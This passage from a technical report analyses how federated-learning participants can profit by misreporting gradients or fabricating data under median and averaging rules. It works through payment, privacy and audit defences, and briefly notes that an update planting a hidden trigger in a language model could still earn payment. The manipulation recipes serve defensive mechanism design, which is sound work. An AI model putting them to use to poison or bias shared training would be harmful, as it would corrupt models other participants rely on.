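Let the three workers' vectors Ht be (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0.5). Their median is (1, 0.5). The third worker can instead act in every round as if its vector were (2, 0), which means adding 0.5 to the second entry of its gradient. The median is then (1, 0), and training rests at a different model. With a learning rate below 0.4, training converges in both cases. The losses are as follows (own calculation):

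| | Final model if all are truthful: (0.6, −0.3) | Final model after the lie: (1, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 0.225 | 0.5 |
| Worker 2 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Worker 3 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| Average | 0.283 | 0.408 |

The third worker cuts its loss by 55 percent, and the average loss rises by 44 percent. The lie would also benefit a worker that cared only about the distance between the final model and its target, (1.6, −1.1), because that distance falls from 1.28 to 0.67.

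At the truthful resting point, worker 3's gradient is (−1, 0), so worker 3 wants the first parameter to rise and is indifferent to small changes in the second. Its report in the first coordinate is already the lowest, so it can't raise the first parameter by reporting a lower value there. Instead, it lies about the second coordinate, which makes the server lower the second parameter. Because the parameters interact, this lowers every worker's gradient in the first coordinate. Worker 2's gradient there falls from zero to a negative value, which makes the median negative. The server then raises the first parameter, although worker 1 still wants it to fall.

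In the first round, this lie changes the combined gradient from (0, 0) to (0, 0.5), which is further from the third worker's own gradient, as the one-round theorem requires. The worker accepts a slightly worse combined gradient because it leads to a better model later.

No other constant lie does better for this worker, but a lie that changes over time can do better. Suppose the model has settled at (1, −0.8) and the learning rate is 0.1. If the worker acts in the last round as if its vector were (2, 1), its loss falls further, from 0.225 to 0.189 (own calculation).

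### Which losses cause the problem

The one-round proof requires separable preferences, and preferences are not separable when parameters interact. In the example, the third worker's error in Hx is (−1, 0) if it tells the truth and (−1, −0.5) if it lies. Lying increases the error in the second coordinate and leaves the first unchanged, but the worker prefers to lie because the errors in the two coordinates partly offset each other.

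Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2020), in *Monotonic Norms and Orthogonal Issues in Multidimensional Voting*, show that when each worker wants to minimize a norm (a measure of length) of the error, the coordinate-wise median is strategyproof if and only if setting any one entry of the error to zero never makes the error longer. This condition is slightly weaker than separability, and many norms satisfy it, including Euclidean distance, the sum of the absolute errors and the largest single error. When the condition fails, they construct reports for which one worker gains by lying.

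Their theorem concerns a single decision, but it also applies to the point where training comes to rest here (own derivation). If every worker acts throughout as if it had some fixed vector Ht, true or false, the server in effect takes one median of those vectors. A worker's final loss is ½uᵀH⁻¹u, where u is the difference between the resulting Hx and the worker's true Ht. With this loss, the condition holds only if H⁻¹, and therefore H, is diagonal. So if any two parameters interact, even weakly, there is some set of targets for which a worker can gain by telling the same lie every round.

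Lying gains a worker little when interactions are weak. If we replace 0.8 in the example with r and leave the vectors Ht unchanged, the third worker's best constant lie reduces its loss by a fraction r² for r up to 0.5. The reduction is 1 percent for r = 0.1, 9 percent for r = 0.3 and 25 percent for r = 0.5 (own calculation).

Because all three workers have the same H, the server could remove the incentive to lie by taking medians along axes on which H is diagonal, which here are the sum and the difference of the two coordinates. The third worker then has no profitable constant lie, but the truthful result gives it a loss of 1.025. The average loss is 0.408 (own calculation), the same as after the lie under the ordinary median. The exact match is a coincidence, but a truthful rule can lead to an average loss as high as the manipulation it prevents.

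This remedy may fail when the workers' curvature differs. Gershkov and colleagues show that if the weights workers attach to the parameters vary enough, only the original axes work, even without interactions between parameters. When arbitrary interactions are allowed, they recover Border and Jordan's impossibility result.

### Which lies to test

Existing proofs about lying over many rounds don't cover the median. Chakarov and colleagues and Chen and Wang analyse workers who inflate their gradients, but their proofs are for updates that average the workers' influence. Chakarov and colleagues' experiments with a median-based rule support their method but don't extend the proof to that rule. The two-parameter example is an exact calculation for one simple loss. It shows that a worker can gain by lying persistently under the median, but not how often this happens in a neural network or how large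 the gains are.

The result of a test depends on which lie it uses, because inflating gradients is a weak strategy against the median. With an odd number of workers, the median in a coordinate is zero when fewer than half the reports are positive and fewer than half are negative. Multiplying a gradient by 3 doesn't change any signs, so it doesn't change the points where training can settle (own derivation). In the two-parameter example, the third worker gains nothing in the long run by tripling its gradient, but cuts its loss by more than half by adding 0.5 to one entry. With noisy gradients, the sizes of the reports also matter, so inflation may have some effect.

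A designer can therefore test the rule on a small version of the model as follows:

1. Train to the planned end with truthful reports, and record each worker's loss on its own data.
2. Repeat the run with the same starting point and random draws, but let one worker lie throughout. Try constant additions to its gradient as well as inflation, and let it change the lie in the last few rounds.
3. Let pairs of workers choose their lies together, and let one worker take part under several names.
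4. Compare the final losses of the liars and of everyone else with those in the truthful run.

Good places to look for a profitable addition are parameters in which the worker's own gradient is close to zero but which interact strongly with parameters it wants to change. The search can't cover every possible lie, so failing to find a profitable one is weaker evidence than a proof. Finding one is conclusive for the tested setting, and the designer can see from the size of the gain how much a worker would have to lose from lying before honesty became the better choice.

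## Adding payments and audits when the rule is not enough

If tests show that a worker can gain by lying, the server can add a payment rule that charges or pays workers according to their reports. Each worker then has to weigh a better model against a larger bill. Payments also give the server more ways to combine gradients. The truthful rules in Jia's theorem all pick a fixed rank in each coordinate when there are no payments, but suitable payments let the server average the gradients and still give workers a reason to report them honestly.

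### A charge on long gradients

Chakarov and colleagues designed a payment rule for workers who inflate their gradients, as client 1 does in their four-client example. In each round, a worker with gradient g may report

a·g + b·ξ,

where a is at least 1, b is at least 0, and ξ is random noise with an average squared length of 1. The noise represents workers who obscure part of their data or protect their privacy. If worker i reports rᵢ, the server charges it

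pᵢ = C · (|rᵢ|² − average of |rⱼ|² over the other workers).

A worker pays if the squared length of its report is above the average for the other workers, and receives money if it is below. The server can calculate these payments from the reports it already has. They add up to zero in every round, so the server neither profits nor needs a subsidy.

Suppose four workers have the true values 1, 2, 3 and 6 in one coordinate, and the server averages their reports. Each worker's loss in euros is the squared distance between the average and its own value. Suppose also that the first three workers report honestly. Without payments, the fourth worker would report 18, which raises the average from 3 to 6. The table gives the fourth worker's best report for different charges (own calculation).

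| C | Best report if any report is allowed | Best report if the worker may only exaggerate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 1/16 | 9 | 9 |
| 1/8 | 6 | 6 |
| 1/4 | 3.6 | 6 |

With C = 1/8, reporting 18 would reduce the worker's loss by 9 euros but increase its bill by 36, so the worker does better to tell the truth. With C = 1/4, it would rather understate its value. The charge is lowest for a report of zero, whatever the true value. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that workers only exaggerate.

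That assumption excludes some profitable lies. The worker with the value 1 wants a lower average, and with C = 1/8 its best report is −2.33 (own calculation). The proofs don't cover this lie because they assume a is at least 1. Chakarov and colleagues extend them to factors that are random or depend on earlier rounds, and to some changes of direction, but the report's component in the direction of the true gradient must still be at least as long as the true gradient.

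Honest workers may also have to pay. In the example, the worker with the value 6 pays 3.92 euros despite reporting truthfully, and the other three share the money. Smaller batches make a gradient noisier, which increases its expected squared length, so an honest worker that uses them can expect to pay more (own inference).

### How large the charge has to be

The proof bounds a worker's benefit and expected charge in terms of s, the size of the exaggeration, measured as the root mean square of (a − 1)|g|. The benefit from exaggerating is at most K·s, where K depends on the learning rate, the number of workers and how much the worker cares about changes in the model. Exaggerating raises the expected charge by at least C·s². The added charge therefore exceeds the benefit once s exceeds K/C, and the server can keep profitable exaggerations below any chosen size ε by setting C = K/ε.

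The result is approximate incentive compatibility, meaning that if all other workers are honest, a worker that is honest in every round gets an expected payoff within a small, known amount of the best it could get. This is weaker than strategyproofness. A charge that is just high enough when the other workers are honest may be too low when one of them lies. In the four-worker example with C = 1/8, if the worker with the value 1 reports −5, the best report for the worker with the value 6 is 8 (own calculation).

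To choose C, the server also needs to know how much money a better model is worth to each worker. If one hospital values accuracy ten times as much as another, deterring it takes a charge ten times as large, and the hospital has no reason to reveal how much it values accuracy.

The charges in the theorem are impractically large for long training runs. For an early round, K includes the square root of a product with one factor for each later round:

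2(1 − 2ηλ + η²L²),

where η is the learning rate and λ and L are the smallest and largest curvature of the losses. If L is ten times λ, no learning rate makes this factor smaller than 1.98. In the first of 100 rounds, K then contains a multiplier of more than 10¹⁴ (own calculation). Chakarov and colleagues used a constant C in their experiments instead, which the theorem does not cover.

The total an honest worker pays depends on how much gradients differ in length and in random noise. If ζ² and ρ² limit these differences, substituting C = K/ε into the payments gives a bound with a term proportional to (2ζ² + ρ²)/(Nε) for N workers (this is the report's own derivation; the printed bound appears to omit the division by ε). Enforcing honesty more strictly therefore requires larger payments. Adding workers lowers the bound, provided the differences between them don't grow too fast.

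### What the experiments show about the median

Chakarov and colleagues tested the rule on recognising handwritten characters, judging the sentiment of tweets and predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays. They divided each dataset among three clients with different data. One client multiplied its gradient by a fixed factor throughout training, while the other two were honest. They averaged each result over ten runs.

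Under averaging without payments, the client gained by exaggerating in the character and Shakespeare tasks, but only marginally in the tweet task. With a large enough C, exaggerating lowered the client's payoff after payments. The same pattern held under the coordinate-wise median, although exaggeration had a smaller effect with or without payments. Chakarov and colleagues plot the median results without stating the size of the gains, so the experiments support the direction of the effect but don't show how much money is at stake under the median.

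The experiments also tested only inflation and added noise. Inflation is a weak strategy against the median, and this payment rule can encourage other lies. Suppose the truthful reports are 0, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The worker with the value 10 can reduce its charge by 91C by reporting 3, without changing the median. The worker with the value 3 also gains by understating. If its loss is the squared distance between its value and the result, and C = 1/4, its best report is 2.4, which becomes the new median (own calculation). Without the payments, both workers would do best to tell the truth in a single round.

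The payments can reward the persistent lie from the previous section, in which a worker added 0.5 to one entry of its gradient. Once training has settled under that lie, the worker's true gradient is (−1, −0.5), but it reports (−1, 0). This report is shorter, so the worker pays 0.25C less in every round (own calculation). A designer who combines this payment rule with the median should therefore also test understatement and changes to single entries.

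### Payments without a server

Chen and Wang developed a payment rule for networks in which agents exchange parameters with their neighbours without a server. Their formula for averaging, given in the first section, implies that if one of ten agents multiplies its gradients by 5 in every round, its own squared error eventually falls to about 51 percent of what it would be under honest reporting.

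After each round, two neighbours i and j compare how abruptly their parameters changed course. For agent i they calculate

Dᵢ = |new θᵢ − 2 · current θᵢ + previous θᵢ|²,

and the agent with the larger value pays the other C times the difference. If one agent's parameter goes from 1 to 0.9 to 0.85, its D is 0.0025. If its neighbour's goes from 1 to 0.9 to 0.6, its D is 0.04. With C = 100, the neighbour pays 3.75 (own calculation). Both agents have all the parameters in the formula, so each can check the bill. Chen and Wang use this double difference because the ordinary error of honest training contributes less to it than to the change over a single round.

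The main theoretical advance is a limit on the total gain from lying that stays finite over any number of rounds. The learning rate falls in proportion to (t + 1)^(−v), where t is the round, and the payment coefficient rises so that the largest profitable lie falls in proportion to (t + 1)^(−r). The possible gain in a round is roughly the product of the two, so it falls in proportion to (t + 1)^(−(v + r)), and the total is finite if v + r is greater than 1. With the experiments' values of v = 0.55 and r = 0.51, the total is less than 18 times the first term, however long training lasts (own calculation). The limit in Chakarov and colleagues' theorem is finite only for a finite number of rounds.

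Chen and Wang also prove that training converges to the exact optimum for convex losses, even though agents may still gain from small lies. But like Chakarov and colleagues' guarantee, this one assumes that the other agents are honest and covers only averaging, inflation and added noise. Chen and Wang argue that full strategyproofness is impossible unless a central authority has everyone's true information.

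In the experiments, five agents in a ring trained on the character and Shakespeare data, and two of them lied. Without payments, the two liars gained on average from both inflation and noise. With high enough payments, honesty was best for them. Testing two liars goes slightly beyond the theorem, which considers one liar at a time, but the agents did not look for other kinds of lies.

### Competitors who add noise

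Some workers also gain when the others end up with a worse model. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) studies such competitors, for example firms that sell recommendations in the same market. In the one-round version, each firm estimates a common mean, and its payoff is the other firms' average squared error minus a multiple of its own squared error.

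In this game, a firm can add noise without making its own estimate worse, because it knows what noise it added and can subtract the noise's effect from the average that the server returns. The other firms can't, so with ten firms, noise of variance v increases the squared error of the average they use by v/100. The firm therefore wants to add as much noise as possible. Dorner and colleagues find that such incentives can make collaboration useless.

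A charge on squared length would cost the firm C·v on average, so any C above 0.01 would remove the incentive in this example (own calculation). Dorner and colleagues use a related idea from peer prediction, which elicits honest ratings by paying raters according to how well their ratings predict those of others. They penalise suspicious reports with side payments that cancel out on average when all firms are honest, so firms still have a reason to take part.

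For mean estimation, the paper also proposes a version without money, in which the server returns a noisier estimate to firms it suspects of cheating. This works because the firms want a good estimate, but it would not deter a saboteur who has no use for the model. The theory for training over many rounds uses payments and covers only cheating by adding noise.

Because the median clips each report, it provides some protection against such noise without payments, though less when there are only a few firms.

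### Charging workers for the harm they cause

Economists have a more general solution, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. The server trains the model that minimises the total reported loss and charges each worker for the harm its participation does to the others. Worker i pays

(the others' total loss with the chosen model) − (the lowest total loss the others could have had without worker i).

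Suppose three workers have the targets 0, 1 and 5, and each one's loss is the squared distance from its target. The best model for the group is 2, and the payments are as follows (own calculation):

| Target | Loss at 2 | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 9 | 4.5 |

If the third worker claimed a target of 8, the model would move to 3. The worker's loss would fall by 5, but its payment would rise by 8. In general, a worker's loss plus its payment equals the group's total loss minus an amount the worker can't affect, so the worker does best when the server minimises the true total. This holds for any fixed reports from the others. VCG is therefore strategyproof, unlike the two approximate rules, and it doesn't sacrifice accuracy as the median does.

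Calculating the payments is difficult in practice because the server has to know what would have happened without each worker. In *Faithful Edge Federated Learning*, Zhang, Wei and Berry (2021) note that this requires one extra optimisation per worker, so with 100 workers the server would train 101 models. They instead approximate the payments with incremental computations whose overhead grows only logarithmically with the number of workers. Their guarantees hold approximately and with high probability, because workers don't know their own data distributions exactly. Their analysis suggests that workers with unusual data and relatively many samples have the strongest reasons to manipulate training or leave.

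VCG payments also don't generally add up to zero. In the example, the workers pay 7 in total, and returning this money in a way that depends on their reports could restore the incentive to lie. Chen and Wang add that if a payment rule relies on separately reported losses, workers can lie about those as well as their gradients.

Coalitions also remain a problem. If the workers with targets 0 and 1 claim −1 and −0.5, the model moves to 1.17. Loss plus payment falls from 6 to 3.71 for the first worker and from 1.5 to 1.42 for the second, so both gain without either compensating the other (own calculation).

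### Workers who gain from damage

A charge deters a participant from lying only if it exceeds what the participant gains by lying. A competitor who expects to earn a million euros from a ruined model will accept a charge of a thousand euros. The server must also be able to collect the charge, which may require a deposit if participants can leave at any time (own inference).

Some attacks cost the attacker nothing under these rules. In the earlier eleven-worker example, four malicious workers reversed the sign of the combined gradient by each reporting −2. Chakarov and colleagues' payment rule would pay each of them 0.7C (own calculation), because −2 is smaller in magnitude than the root mean square of the other workers' reports. Chen and Wang acknowledge that their rule may also pay malicious agents who consistently use very small gradients, and leave such agents to future work.

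Payments of this kind can also attract participants who do no work. A worker that always sends a zero gradient never pays under Chakarov and colleagues' rule, and it receives money whenever another worker sends a non-zero one. It could collect several payments by registering under several names (own inference). Chen and Wang argue that free-riding is not worthwhile under their rule, because zero gradients don't reliably reduce the measured change in the parameters and the free-rider ends up with a worse model. But a worse model would not deter someone who joins only for the money.

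A server that expects sabotage still needs the median, the trimmed mean or another robust rule even if it also uses payments. The theorems about payments don't cover using both together.

### Adding noise instead of charging

Differential privacy can reduce the incentive to lie without payments. The server adds random noise so that changing one worker's report has little effect on the probability of any result. If each probability can change by a factor of at most e^ε, a lie can raise the worker's expected benefit by at most the same factor, provided the benefit is never negative. This limits the increase to 10.5 percent when ε = 0.1, but allows up to 172 percent when ε = 1, which is practically no protection (own calculation).

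The noise makes lying almost useless. But a worker loses no money by lying, so it may still lie for a small gain.

Differential privacy lowers accuracy, especially with few workers. Suppose 100 workers report values between −1 and 1 and the server averages them. One worker can change the average by up to 0.02, and the standard method for ε = 0.1 adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.28. With 10,000 workers, the standard deviation is 0.0028. These figures are for one coordinate in one round. If 1,000 rounds share the same total ε, the simplest privacy accounting requires 1,000 times as much noise in each round, or a standard deviation of 2.8 with 10,000 workers (own calculation). Better accounting reduces the extra noise but doesn't eliminate it.

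Chen and Wang cite the accuracy lost to privacy noise as a reason to prefer payments. Luo and colleagues consider this loss poorly understood for large language models, and warn that noise with little effect on a small model may substantially degrade one with a billion parameters.

Noise can also protect privacy, which may justify adding it even when the incentive effect is small. The payment rule then has to distinguish agreed noise from cheating. Chakarov and colleagues say their guarantee can be adapted to let every worker add noise up to a common limit. But noise that workers add themselves also makes the median and trimmed mean easier to bias, as explained earlier.

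### What an audit can establish

An auditor can repeat a worker's computation instead of inferring dishonesty from the length of the reported gradient. For this, the auditor needs the data, the model from that round and the random choices that determined the batch. If the recomputed gradient matches the report, the worker did what it claimed to do with those data. Different chips and number formats round differently, so the auditor has to allow some tolerance, and a lie within that tolerance will pass.

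An audit can detect hardware faults and invented or inflated gradients. It can't show that the data are true, and workers can often use false data to produce the gradient they want. Consider a linear regression with the loss ½(θ·x − y)² for a data point with features x and outcome y. Its gradient is (θ·x − y)·x. To produce any non-zero gradient v, a worker can invent one data point:

x = v/|v| and y = θ·x − |v|.

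With θ = (1, 2) and v = (3, 4), this gives x = (0.6, 0.8) and y = −2.8, and the gradient is exactly (3, 4) (own calculation). An auditor who recomputes the gradient will find no error.

The server can require workers to commit to a dataset before training, for example by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of it. A worker then can't invent new data every round, but it can still prepare a false dataset that distorts its gradients in the same way throughout training. Multiplying all features and outcomes by √3 triples the gradient at every parameter setting. By changing only the outcomes, a worker can add a fixed vector to every gradient, provided its features vary in every direction (own derivation). This kind of lie benefited the worker under the median over many rounds.

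In a separate 2022 paper on data poisoning, Farhadkhani and colleagues proved a more general equivalence for personalised federated learning, where each participant also has its own model. They showed that false data can reproduce any attack on gradients if the system learns reliably from honest data. Rules about valid data, such as limits on an image's pixel values, can still make attacks harder.

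To find false data, the auditor has to compare them with something outside the training system, such as hospital records or a second expert's labels. Checking a random sample can be enough. If 5 percent of a worker's labels are false, an auditor who checks 60 random records has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false label (own calculation). But one wrong label may be an honest mistake, so the auditor must also decide how many errors justify a penalty.

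The auditor doesn't have to check every round either. If a lie is worth 100 euros and the chance of detection is 5 percent, a penalty above 2,000 euros makes lying unprofitable on average (own calculation). With a 5 percent chance of an audit in each round, a worker that lies for 60 rounds will almost certainly face an audit, but a worker that lies only in the last round will probably escape. The auditor should check the final rounds more often, since the previous section showed that late lies can be profitable.

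Kim and colleagues treat audits as part of a design problem that also includes how the server evaluates participants and what it tells them. They distinguish the model's real benefit from the metric that determines rewards. Their manipulability index measures how much a participant can improve the metric per unit of harm to the real benefit, and their price of gaming measures the harm when a given share of participants game the metric.

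They recommend combining public tests with private or randomised ones, so that participants can't optimise for a known test. They also give a simple method for deciding whom to audit on a limited budget. The method is guaranteed to do at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, as well as the best possible allocation. Even the best allocation may miss many cheaters, so the method may catch fewer than 63 percent of them.

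Kim and colleagues warn that penalties that are too strong discourage harmless cooperation, while penalties that are too weak let harmful gaming continue. Near certain thresholds, a small change in penalties can cause many participants to leave. Privacy protection makes the right balance harder to find because it hides the behaviour that an auditor wants to inspect. Their simulations and a federated experiment with images of clothing agree with these predictions, but a real consortium would have to estimate its own thresholds.

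### Paying for useful updates

A server with reliable test data can pay clients based on how their updates affect the model. In *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (Commey, Sarpong and colleagues, 2025), the server has 200 private test examples. If a client's model has a loss below 2.5 on these examples, the server pays the client 10 units and includes its model in the average. Otherwise it pays nothing and discards the model. Taking part costs each client 2 units, so an honest client normally earns 8 and a rejected one loses 2.

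The tests used 100 clients with uneven data. When half of them trained on labels shifted by one class, the method reached 96.7 percent accuracy on handwritten digits, against 43.5 percent for averaging and 81.6 percent for Krum. On images of clothing, it reached 80.7 percent and Krum 0.33 percent. Krum's score is far below the 10 percent expected from guessing, probably because it picked a model trained on shifted labels (own inference). Commey and colleagues did not compare the method with the median or trimmed mean, which have no guarantee when half the clients are malicious.

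The server protected the model here by using the private data to reject bad updates. The payments play a smaller role, because the analysis counts only an attacker's payment and costs and omits any benefit from doing damage. The threshold is also very lenient. A model that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10 percent has a loss of 2.30, so a client could submit it without training and still earn 10 units (own calculation). A client that moderately exaggerates the influence of its own data might also pass. The method is therefore better suited to stopping crude sabotage than self-interested misreporting.

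Open networks for training language models also pay contributors for measured usefulness. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run from the first section, validators compared the model's loss before and after applying a contributor's update, and contributors earned tokens according to the results. The system checked that contributors did different work. The 72-billion-parameter run by Lidin and colleagues also selected contributions by score.

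Most of these contributors probably care more about the payment than about which data the model fits best, so their incentives depend mainly on the score. Suppose a model has one parameter x, currently 1, and the loss x²/2. An honest update that moves x to 0.9 reduces the loss by 0.095, while an update ten times as large reduces it by 0.5 (own calculation). Contributors would therefore earn more by inflating their updates, unless the server scaled all updates to a common length before scoring them. A contributor that copied someone else's update would get the same score without doing the work, which is why the check for different work matters.

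A score based on ordinary text can also reward an update that plants a hidden trigger. If the trigger leaves performance on ordinary data unchanged, as in the image tests by Tijani and colleagues, the update could earn a normal payment (own inference). A good final model doesn't show that contributors were honest either, because some may have received payment for copied or worthless updates that did little harm.

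Luo and colleagues discuss two simpler ways to calculate rewards. A network can pay for computing time, but this doesn't show whether the work was useful. It can also use Shapley values, which average a participant's contribution to model quality over all possible groups of participants. With 20 participants there are about a million such groups (own calculation), so in practice the network has to estimate these values. Luo and colleagues add that the values change with the aggregation rule. Neither method accounts for the fact that the same work may be worth much more at a critical stage of training than after progress has stalled. They consider it an open problem to find a reward rule that reflects timing, resists gaming and needs little enough computation to apply during training.

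Paying participants to contribute more data is a separate problem. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) studies participants who each want a model that is accurate on their own kind of data but would rather have others collect the data. In one example, Alice mostly sees one of two cases and Bob mostly sees the other, and one labelled example from each person is usually enough for both. If Bob contributes nothing and Alice sees his case only 2 percent of the time, she needs about 50 examples on average to see it once (own calculation).

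Procaccia and colleagues propose that a planner calculate how much each participant should contribute and reimburse exactly what that contribution costs. Participants then have no reason to lie about what kind of data they have. But the model assumes that the samples are genuine and that the server trains on them correctly, so a network would still need other safeguards against false data and inflated gradients.
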